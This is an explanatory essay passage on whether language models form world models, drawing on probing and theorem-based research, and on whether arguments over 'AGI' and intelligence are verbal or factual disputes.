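Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network trained to predict planets' orbits would learn Newton's law of gravitation. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, and had a program search for the formula that best fitted its answers. Across five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all nonsensical.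 Three left out distance, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)). The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time when applied to a simple predictor that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure partly to how the network received its data. The earlier team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word. The network therefore had to learn that neighbouring bins were close together in space. It learned this only roughly, so it had little chance of finding a law that depends on distance.

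Liu and colleagues gave their networks ordinary numbers instead, and added small random errors during training so that the networks learned to recover from their own mistakes. What the networks learned depended on how many past positions they were given. With 100, a probe could read the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, but the force less well. With only two, the reverse was true. The network given 100 positions was closer to Kepler than to Newton, and it made better predictions.

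So networks of this type can represent the force, and the 2025 result does not show a fixed limit. But the networks did not come to represent it just by learning to predict accurately. The researchers had to restrict the information available to the network, and they chose the restriction using their knowledge of Newton's laws. They also relied on probes and did not test whether altering the network's representation of the force changed its predictions accordingly, so their evidence is weaker than the Othello evidence in that respect.

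The 2025 paper also tested networks trained to predict Othello moves. After further training to draw the board, a network often drew the wrong position, but one with the same legal moves. Vafa and colleagues say that it had recovered "enough of" the board to predict moves. Their figures suggest that the original training was still very useful for another task. When asked which colour had more discs, a network that had first learned to predict moves was right 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for one that started from scratch.

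### A theorem about general agents

Each of these networks performed one narrow task. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a property that any system able to pursue many different goals must have.

Suppose a robot works in a building with a sticky door that opens on 30 per cent of pushes. A tester asks it to press a red or blue button and then push the door 100 times. If it presses red, it succeeds if the door opens k times or fewer. If it presses blue, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. A robot that is good at achieving its goals will press blue when k is 10 and red when k is 50. By changing k and finding where the robot switches, the tester can work out that the door opens about 30 per cent of the time, without looking inside the robot or touching the door.

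The theorem applies this idea to every action in every situation. It assumes that:

- the environment has a finite number of states, its rules don't change, and any state can eventually be reached from any other
- the agent can see the full state, and does not act at random
- for every goal made of up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

If P is the true probability that an action leads to a certain result, the tester can then estimate it with an error of at most

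√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For the robot, P is 0.3. Each push counts as two steps and the button as one, so n is 201. If δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.048, so the tester's estimate will lie between about 0.25 and 0.35. Longer goals and better performance make the estimate more accurate.

Richens and colleagues also proved that nobody can recover anything about the probabilities from the choices of an agent with only immediate goals, even if it chooses each action perfectly. This fits the Manhattan results, where a model could choose legal turns one at a time despite having a bad map.

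Real agents seldom meet the third assumption, because they fail completely at some goals. The researchers therefore trained agents in a small artificial world with 20 states and five actions. These agents also failed completely at some goals, but a version of the method still recovered the world's rules with a low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that act partly at random and to agents that cannot see everything. Cifuentes calls the second extension somewhat counterintuitive, because such an agent can achieve a goal without knowing it. Cifuentes also thinks the result might fail if speed mattered.

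The theorem matters to this dispute because the tester recovers what critics ask for, a model of what each action does in each state. The theorem holds however the agent was built. Anyone who accepts that a language model is a general agent in the theorem's sense must therefore accept that its choices contain a world model.

But the theorem proves less than the paper's title suggests. As Richens and colleagues say, it shows that a world model is encoded in the agent's behavior, not that the agent uses the model to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history would also meet the theorem's assumptions, so meeting them doesn't show that an agent has the richness Block thought intelligence requires. Nobody has shown that a language model meets these assumptions in an environment as complicated as an office. GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games comes closer,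 but each level of those games has one goal, and the theorem requires success at many goals in the same world.

### Current large models

Most of the detailed experiments used small networks trained on one kind of data, but there is evidence of recombinable symbols in a large one. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) studied how Meta's Llama3-70B works out abstract rules. Suppose the model reads "red, blue, red", then "cup, hat, cup", then "tree, lamp". In early layers, some parts of the network replace each word with something like a variable, so that all three groups begin A, B. Parts in the middle layers predict that the next variable is A. Parts in later layers look up what A stands for in the third group and produce "tree".

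*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reproduced the first of these stages in a small network, where swapping the activity of three components between texts with different rules had the expected effect. This is evidence of symbols in the critics' sense, since the same rule works whatever the words are. But a three-word pattern is very simple, and researchers don't yet know how much of a model's reasoning about law or chemistry works this way.

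The evidence about world models in large systems is more mixed, and much of it is old. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that a rough map of the world can be read from a language model's internal representations of places, but such a map doesn't show whether the model represents the effects of actions. When Vafa and colleagues gave models puzzles about where three people were sitting, GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two sets of clues left the same seating plans possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues could follow, and it scored 0.21 out of 1 on this test. The best of the eight models scored 0.53.

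The 2025 orbit paper included a small test of o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the others. Most of the results were poor. The prompt did not say that the numbers were forces, though, so the models may have failed to recognise Newton's law even if they could have stated it when asked, which is a different weakness from never having learned it.

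*From Word to World* (2025) asked models to predict what would happen next in simulated environments described in text. In SciWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 57 per cent of the time, and 73 per cent after seeing three examples. In a more open-ended shopping environment, results levelled off in the mid-50s. Even 73 per cent is low for planning, because if the errors were independent, a model would get five steps in a row right only about 21 per cent of the time.

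In November 2026, *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and three other models write world models as explicit lists of states, actions and probabilities. For games, it compared these world models with versions written by people. GPT-5.6 Sol came closer to the human versions than Claude Opus 5, but on average both fell well short of a full match. The test measures how well a model can write down how a game works, which may differ from how well it represents the game internally. Most good chess players, for example, would struggle to write a complete formal description of chess.

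*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) describes models as "often reactive rather than truly predictive" in its summary of the field. The failures it cites date from 2023 and 2024, before models learned to reason at length, so they are weak evidence about models in late 2026.

The small experiments still show that learning to predict can produce a usable representation of the world, and that a network can predict very well without a coherent one. They don't show which has happened in a particular large model. Liu and colleagues got opposite results from nearly identical networks by changing how much input each could use, and a large language model differs from all of these networks in much bigger ways. Its developers have trained it on physics textbooks as well as descriptions of orbits, and on a great many other tasks.

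### What a decisive experiment would look like

Researchers could test whether a model builds a world model by inventing a game unlike any in its training data and letting it learn by playing. If it has built one, it should treat a position the same way however the game reached it, and it should do well at goals it has never played for, such as losing in exactly ten moves. If researchers alter its internal representation of where one object is, every decision that depends on that object should change to match, whatever the goal. To test for symbols, they could also swap the roles of two objects and see whether the model applies the old rules to the new arrangement without relearning them. A model that passed all these tests in many unrelated games would be very hard to describe as a collection of shortcuts.

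A critic needs more than a mistake to show that a model lacks a world model of a game. The critic should say in advance which shortcut the model is using, and construct a position where the shortcut and the real rules lead to different moves, as the detours in Manhattan did. If the model follows the shortcut, and altering its supposed representation of the board doesn't change its moves, it has no working world model of that game. The critic would need to find this in many games, since people also rely on shortcuts in places they know well.

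Outsiders can run the part of these experiments that examines a model's internals only on models whose developers publish the weights. The behavioral part, which uses the method of Richens and colleagues, needs only the model's choices, so anyone with access to a private model could try it today.

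## Whether the dispute is about words or facts

In 1907 the philosopher William James described an argument about a man walking around a tree with a squirrel on its trunk. The squirrel moves too, always keeping the trunk between them, and people disagree over whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it requires getting behind it. James thought that once people had separated these two meanings, they had nothing left to argue about.

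The philosopher David Chalmers uses this story in *Verbal Disputes* to explain when a dispute is only about words. He calls a dispute over a sentence verbal if the parties disagree about what some expression in it means, and the whole dispute arises from that disagreement. Arguments about whether language models are intelligent could be verbal, since the parties often accept the same test results but define intelligence differently.

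### Banning the word

Chalmers's test for a verbal dispute has three steps.

1. Forbid the disputed word.
2. Look for a sentence without it that the parties still disagree about, and that was part of what they were arguing over.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was not only about the word. If there isn't, it was verbal.

People who argue about whether Pluto is a planet would probably agree if they first settled what "planet" means, but settling what "killed" means would not end the argument about whether Lee Harvey Oswald killed President Kennedy.

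Chalmers points out that two people can have a verbal dispute over a sentence while two others have a factual dispute over the same sentence. For example, two researchers who trust the same benchmark scores may disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI only because they define "AGI" differently. If one of them instead suspects that the company trained the model on the answers, they also disagree about what the model can do.

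Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and reasoning, gave similar advice in *Taboo Your Words* (2008), named after a party game in which players describe a word without saying it. In his example, Albert and Barry argue over whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. Albert says yes because the air vibrates, and Barry says no because nobody hears anything. They agree once they stop using the word "sound". Yudkowsky recommends avoiding a troublesome word and its synonyms before trying to define it. He suggests that people instead describe what they expect to observe and what they think is happening inside the thing they are discussing.

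The method can be unfair to someone whose idea is hard to put in other words. Failing to explain red to someone who has never seen it doesn't show that red is an illusion. Chalmers thinks some concepts are basic in this way. So if a critic of language models can't restate a claim about "understanding" in other words, we have reason to suspect that the dispute is verbal, but not proof.

### Three pairs of opponents

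Agüera y Arcas says AGI arrived with the first large language models, and Bach says it has not arrived. Without using the words "AGI" or "intelligent", Agüera y Arcas could say that users were able to give those models almost any task they could describe, and Bach could say that the models read far more than a person does and learn less well from it. Each could accept the other's statement. They might still disagree about whether anyone can build a system that learns as much from far less text, but Agüera y Arcas's claim about the existing models doesn't depend on whether that is possible.

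The two sides may also disagree about which property deserves more attention, which isn't a dispute about words. People who agree on how much text the models were trained on may still disagree about whether to spend the next billion dollars on larger models or on more efficient learning.

The second pair is Chen and colleagues, who think the models are generally intelligent, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues, who don't. Banning the word resolves much less of their dispute, because both sides think general intelligence requires competence across many domains. Chen and colleagues would say that the models do at least as well as an individual person in many fields. Quattrociocchi and colleagues would say that the models do well under test conditions and become unreliable when conditions change. These claims lead to different predictions about how a model will do on unfamiliar work.

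In The Yale Review, Melanie Mitchell describes evidence on this question from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. The small kiwis still count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, not 185. Every model the researchers tested in 2025 did substantially worse on the altered problems than on the originals. To settle the disagreement, someone would need to give current models and people the same altered problems, in many subjects, and compare how much each group's scores fall.

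Evidence can also shift a factual disagreement in a way it can't shift a verbal one. In February 2026 a commenter at Leiter Reports quoted a paper in which leading models scored 2 to 14 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, and concluded that there was ample room for improvement. In OpenAI's table of September 2026, the best Claude model scored 65 per cent using tools. The tools make the comparison inexact, but anyone who based their doubts on the old scores now has less reason for them.

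Quattrociocchi and colleagues also object that models lack lasting goals. Chen and colleagues agree that models don't form goals independently, so on this point the two sides disagree only about whether general intelligence requires goals.

The third pair is Chen and colleagues and Tim Maudlin, who thinks intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers. They agree about what Block's lookup table would do. Maudlin would object if someone insisted on calling the table intelligent, but he and that person would expect the same behavior from it.

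Language models are a harder case because nobody knows enough about how they work. Maudlin's claim, restated without the word "intelligent", is that a model's processing is not appropriately similar to a person's. This is partly a factual claim, but he acknowledges at Daily Nous that we don't understand how people's processing works either. It is also partly about which similarities matter, and more neuroscience would not settle that by itself.

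This table sorts what each pair could still disagree about.

| Pair | Facts | What matters | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Bach | Whether a system could learn as much from far less text | Wide range or efficient learning | Whether "AGI" implies efficient learning |
| Chen and colleagues and Quattrociocchi and colleagues | How well models cope when tasks change or evidence is poor | How much reliability and lasting goals are worth | Whether "AGI" implies lasting goals |
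| Chen and colleagues and Maudlin | How a model's processing compares with a person's | Which similarities are important | Whether "intelligent" describes behaviour or its source |

Agüera y Arcas and Bach disagree mostly about words and priorities. Chen and colleagues disagree with Quattrociocchi and colleagues mostly about facts, and experimenters could make progress on that dispute now. The facts that would most help resolve the dispute with Maudlin are the hardest to get.

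A commenter at Leiter Reports who works on these questions suggests asking whether experiments show that a model carries out a particular algorithm, or uses a consistent world model to produce its answers. Researchers can investigate both questions without deciding what intelligence is. In the Daily Nous discussion, the philosopher Cameron Buckner notes that most major AI textbooks similarly replace "intelligence" with rational decision-making early on.

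### Agreement can be verbal too

Yudkowsky warned that a shared word can hide disagreement. He guessed that if a group of futurists were asked whether artificial intelligence would exist in thirty years, at least half would say yes and think they agreed. If they had to describe what they expected without using the term, they might find that their expectations were very different.

Jensen Huang and Agüera y Arcas both say that AGI has arrived. But in March 2026 Huang meant that AI could build a billion-dollar company, while Agüera y Arcas was referring to the first large language models, which could not do that. We can therefore infer very little from their agreement about what either of them thinks a model can do.

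The same problem affects surveys. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, most of them AI researchers. In it, 76 per cent of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current AI approaches would produce AGI. They were forecasting what a method would achieve, but people often cite the figure as evidence that experts don't think language models are generally intelligent. Someone who thought that AGI needed a new method could give the same answer as someone who thought that AGI was impossible.

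The answers also depended on what each person meant by "AGI" and "current approaches". One researcher might have been thinking of a robot that can do any job, and another of a program that passes university exams. Training models to reason at length was still new, and some would have counted it as scaling up, others as a new approach. The survey is good evidence that many researchers doubted larger models would be enough to reach AGI as they understood it, but poor evidence about whether the models of late 2026 meet any particular definition.

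### Are people generally intelligent?

Some researchers think that "general intelligence" is a bad concept that more careful definitions won't fix. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, argue that even people don't have it. They say that evolution equipped people for a limited set of tasks that helped them survive, and that people think they are general because they can't see their own blind spots. People find walking across a cluttered room easier than playing chess, but chess turned out to be much easier for computers.

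Their most provocative example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the greatest chess player ever. They say that he is not objectively good at chess, because it is now easy to write a program that plays far better. Chalmers describes a similar disagreement, in which one person says that the basketball player Michael Jordan is tall, meaning tall for an academic, and another denies it, meaning tall for a basketball player. The two agree about his height. In the same way, everyone can agree that Carlsen beats other people and loses to computers, so whether he is "good" depends on which of them he is compared with.

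Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that LeCun's view confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, which Legg and Hutter's formula measures. In their view, the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt this, but their main answer is that it wouldn't matter even if it were true, because real people have limited time, memory and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

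Suppose a rule looks at 20 switches and answers yes or no. The switches have 2²⁰ arrangements, or about a million, and the rule can give either answer for each, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible rules, a number more than 315,000 digits long. Nearly all of these rules have no useful pattern, so learning one would mean memorising about a million separate answers. With 100 switches, no machine on Earth could store the answers.

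Goldfeder and colleagues are right that people are not general in this sense, but no machine could be either. A word that applies to nothing is not much use for comparing things, so there is good reason to let "general" mean something weaker. Hassabis could accept everything they say about people's limits and still call people general, because he is talking about what a brain could do without those limits. This looks like another verbal dispute, except for the question of whether a brain could learn anything computable.

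They go on to reject most existing definitions of AGI, for one of three reasons:

- Not feasible: no system with finite resources could meet the definition.
- Not consistent: the definition claims to be about generality but covers only what people do, or only what they do for pay.
- Not assessable: testers would have to check an ever-growing list of tasks.

They call Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible. This seems too harsh, because the formula gives more weight to simple environments and sets no pass mark, so a system could score highly without mastering every environment.

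Goldfeder and colleagues also apply the "no free lunch" theorem to definitions that could require success at anything. According to the theorem, no learning method is better than any other on average across all possible problems. Suppose a program has to predict the next digit in a string of 0s and 1s, and every possible string is equally likely. Half the strings that match what it has seen continue with 0 and half with 1, so every method is right half the time. The theorem rules out a method that is best at everything, but the problems people care about usually have patterns, and one method can be better than another at a very wide range of those problems.

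They suggest a different goal, which they call superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system with it could learn to outperform people at any important task people do, and could also do useful tasks that people can't. They argue that a definition based on learning has a natural measure, which is how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. That is an advantage, but people who can't agree on which tasks make a system "general" may find it just as hard to agree on which tasks are "important".

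Goldfeder and colleagues expect the reply that the dispute is just semantics. They answer that words matter a great deal when they define a field's goal, because researchers who treat people as the model of generality may aim only to copy them. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) also objects to AGI as a goal, saying that talk of it has drawn the field into controversy instead of helping researchers agree on what to aim for. These disagreements are about what to build, and they would continue even if everyone stopped saying "AGI".

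### Is there one scale?

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, make a more moderate criticism. They accept that a system can have more or less general intelligence, which they understand as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. But they deny that every system has a place on a single scale running from insects through people to superintelligence. Any formula that reduced so many abilities to one number would be arbitrary, because another, about equally reasonable formula would give a very different result.

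Suppose one system scores 90 for language and 40 for vision, and another scores 60 and 80. The first system wins by 75 to 66 if language counts for 70 per cent of the total, but the second wins by 72 to 60 if language counts for 40 per cent. We cannot determine which weighting is right from facts about the systems.

If one system is better than another at everything, it scores higher however the tasks are weighted. We can therefore say, without a universal scale, that a person is more generally intelligent than a thermostat and that the best models of 2026 are more generally intelligent than GPT-3. When a model is much better than a person at some things and much worse at others, the result depends on the weighting. Such comparisons often have no definite answer, although the term "human-level" suggests that they do.

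Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange" intelligence because it combines superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make. They conclude that a silly mistake does not by itself show that a system lacks great general intelligence, and that a high IQ test score does not show that it has wide abilities. Their view weakens the arguments of both critics and defenders of the models, because each side tends to argue from striking examples.

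Mitchell (2024) writes in *Science* that many people in AI think of intelligence as the power to achieve a goal, and expect a machine to be able to increase its intelligence by improving its own software. She says most people who study human and animal minds see intelligence as a complicated mixture of general and specialised abilities, suited to a particular way of life. They think it also depends on other people and on culture, so nobody can simply increase it.

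Mitchell compares research on general intelligence to astrobiology, which makes predictions about life on other planets without having observed any. She thinks long-term scientific work, rather than media debates or lawsuits, will settle what "AGI" means. She is probably right that a good theory would help, as chemistry helped people decide what to call gold, but there may be no single thing for a theory of intelligence to discover. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether g, the general factor of intelligence, is real, and Krakauer notes that AI researchers have held a parallel debate largely without referring to the psychologists' one.

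### "AGI is Here"

In late February 2026, a post called *AGI is Here* appeared on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. After using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 for about two weeks, its author tried to recall what he would have expected AGI to do in 2018: reason about new things, make new plans, achieve goals (including intermediate ones it set itself) and attempt most tasks a person can. He thought the models clearly met the first three conditions. They couldn't make a peanut butter sandwich, but he blamed their harnesses for that.

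He called the result "minimum viable AGI", after "minimum viable product", the business term for the simplest version that is good enough to release. He meant that the models were just general enough to make the label reasonable, though they lacked things people had often expected of AGI, such as robot bodies and the ability to keep learning.

One commenter wanted a much stricter rule. AGI contrasts with narrow AI, the commenter argued, so if a typical person can do even one task at a computer that a system can't, the system is narrow. This rule is clear, but it would put a system that can do 999 of 1,000 such tasks in the same category as a chess program. Another commenter predicted that if a system's few remaining failures seemed unimportant, people would start calling it "mostly AGI", and the definition would become vague again.

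Another reply was that "AGI" is no longer "a particularly useful discriminator", meaning that it doesn't separate the cases people now need to tell apart. The commenter thought it would be more alarming, and more convincing, to describe what AI could do three years ago, last year and last month. A further suggestion was to replace the single threshold with several, such as a model that can copy itself to another server and earn enough to pay for its own computing, or one that can replace a junior remote office worker. People can debate when these will happen without first agreeing on what "AGI" means.

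The author later explained that he was "freaking out" and hoped the post would lead people to act to reduce the danger from AI. Some readers feared that it would mainly make people anxious, or that people would stop listening if someone announced AGI and little seemed to change. By then they were arguing about the effects of using the word "AGI", which depend on the audience as well as on the models.

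### What vague words are good for

A word can be useful without an exact definition. Nobody can say precisely where health ends and illness begins, or whether a marathon runner with poor eyesight is healthier than someone with perfect eyesight who gets tired on the stairs. But people can tell that someone with pneumonia has become less healthy, and governments can sensibly spend money on public health. Chen and colleagues defend "general intelligence" similarly, saying that there is no "bright line" test for it but that we can recognise clear cases.

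A commenter at Leiter Reports compared intelligence with the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of games, which have no single feature in common. The commenter imagined aliens whose favourite pastime is staring at a rock. People might argue about whether this is a game, since it is a form of play but involves no choices. The word "game" worked well before the aliens arrived, but now a new word would be better. On this view, language models are like the rock-staring, and "human intelligence" was never meant to cover them.

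A vague word also becomes less useful as we get closer to the thing it describes. As a commenter on *AGI is Here* put it, "Which way is my house?" has a simple answer from across the city but not from inside the house. Geoffrey Irving, who works on AI safety, has made a similar comparison to driving to the Bay Area. To extend his comparison, a driver leaving Chicago can head west for days without choosing between San Francisco and San Jose, but needs an address near the end of the trip.

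This is a good defence of how people used "AGI" in 2007, when machines with wide abilities were a long way off and researchers could use the word as a rough direction, but a weaker defence of using it to describe a model in 2026. A doctor deciding whether to operate wants to know the patient's blood pressure and heart function, because "fairly healthy" is too vague. Likewise, someone deciding whether to let a model manage a company's accounts needs to know how often it makes accounting mistakes.

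Another commenter credited the philosopher Toby Ord with the example of friends who walk up a mountain into a cloud. They may never agree on when they entered it, but they still have to decide when to rope themselves together, and for that they need to know how far they can see.

### Moving the goalposts

Defenders of the models often complain that critics change the test whenever a machine passes it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel repeat a remark attributed to John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI: as soon as something works, "no one calls it AI anymore". Mitchell recalls that scholars once predicted that a machine would need general human-level intelligence to beat people at chess, translate between languages or hold a conversation. They were wrong about chess, and many people now say they were wrong about translation and conversation too.

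Whether it is fair to change a test depends on what the test was for. Some people treated excellent chess as evidence of general intelligence because they thought only a generally intelligent machine could play that well. Deep Blue then played excellent chess but could do nothing else, which proved that chess was weaker evidence than they had thought. It was right to look for a better test rather than call Deep Blue generally intelligent because it had passed the old one.

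There is a similar reason to change a test when it stops measuring what it used to measure. Mitchell reports that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before 2021 and much worse on problems published after its training data ended, probably because it had seen the older ones. Replacing the older problems with new ones repairs the test, and the model can still pass it.

The complaint is fairer when critics can't point to any such flaw. Suppose a critic says that a model will be intelligent when it can write a good legal brief. A model then writes many, on unfamiliar cases, and the critic says that it must now write a great novel. Unless the critic has found that the briefs were copied or that their arguments fail, the only reason to replace the old test is that the model passed it. A critic who has called several tests decisive and then withdrawn each one, even for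 good reasons, should become less confident about which tasks require intelligence.

The simplest protection is to say beforehand what passing a test would show, as ARC Prize did with its games. Another is to ask whether people would pass the new test, since a standard most people fail can't be a requirement for having any general intelligence.

Defenders can also change the standard for AGI, by lowering it. For example, they narrowed AGI to mental tasks after robots kept struggling with physical ones. That change may be reasonable, since a person who can't move is no less intelligent, but the difficulty of building robots doesn't justify it. "Minimum viable AGI" also needs a justification beyond the fact that current models would qualify.

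### The use of words

Turing predicted that "the use of words and general educated opinion" would change so much that people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. These are two separate changes. Chalmers gives the example of the narrator of *Moby-Dick*, who calls the whale a fish though he knows that it has lungs and warm blood. The narrator need not disagree with biologists about whales, only about the word "fish". If everyone adopted his usage, the use of the word would change without any change in opinion about whales.

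Chatbots display the word "thinking" while they work on an answer, and people can read it without taking a side in the argument about whether machines have minds. Educated opinion has changed as well, since many people now believe machines can do things they once thought only a person could do. The argument continues, but the philosopher William Rapaport (2026) thinks Turing was right about the more important point, that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether we take a language model to be intelligent.

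The philosopher Daniel Cohnitz observes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* (2020) that the right response to a merely verbal dispute would seem to be to declare it over. Chalmers notes an important exception for disputed words that appear in a law or a contract. People then have to settle what the word means, as OpenAI and Microsoft once had to plan for. Words like "torture" and "terrorism" also affect how people feel about an act, so it matters which acts people call by those names, even when everyone knows what happened.

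"Intelligence" is one of these words. Mitchell reports that two other founders of the field, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, wanted to call it "complex information processing". That name would probably not have led anyone to imagine a companion or a rebellious servant. "AGI" has even stronger associations. *Turing cycles* notes that it brings to mind robots from films and television, such as C-3PO and Commander Data. Salvaggio worries that faith in humanlike thinking machines encourages people to invest money and political effort in them, and would rather have clear descriptions of what the machines do.

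Copyright shows how much a description can affect an argument. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, has defended training models on copyrighted books by comparing it to a person reading textbooks and creating new knowledge. Mitchell thinks nobody could argue this way about a model they regarded as a library. Without words like "read" and "learn", the question is whether a company may copy books to adjust the numbers in a program it then sells. A court might still say yes, but it would have to consider the copying, the product and the effect on authors, and the model's intelligence would not settle the matter.

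Mitchell says that people who see AI as a tool tend to favour regulating it like medical devices, while people who see it as an agent that might turn against us tend to favour stricter rules, such as limits on computing power. But a system can be dangerous under either description. A government that wants to prevent a model from breaking into computers needs to know whether, and under what conditions, the model can do so. The government can find this out without deciding whether the model is intelligent.

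One commenter at Leiter Reports thought that people ask whether language models have human intelligence largely because they want to know whether they owe the models moral consideration, or even the vote. The commenter predicted that society would say no, because saying yes would be inconvenient, and concluded that the models are not humanly intelligent. The conclusion doesn't follow, since an inconvenient claim can be true. Intelligence may also be the wrong test for moral consideration. Most people think it is wrong to hurt a baby or a dog, regardless of how well it reasons. If a model could suffer, that would be a reason to treat it with care even if it met none of the definitions of AGI.
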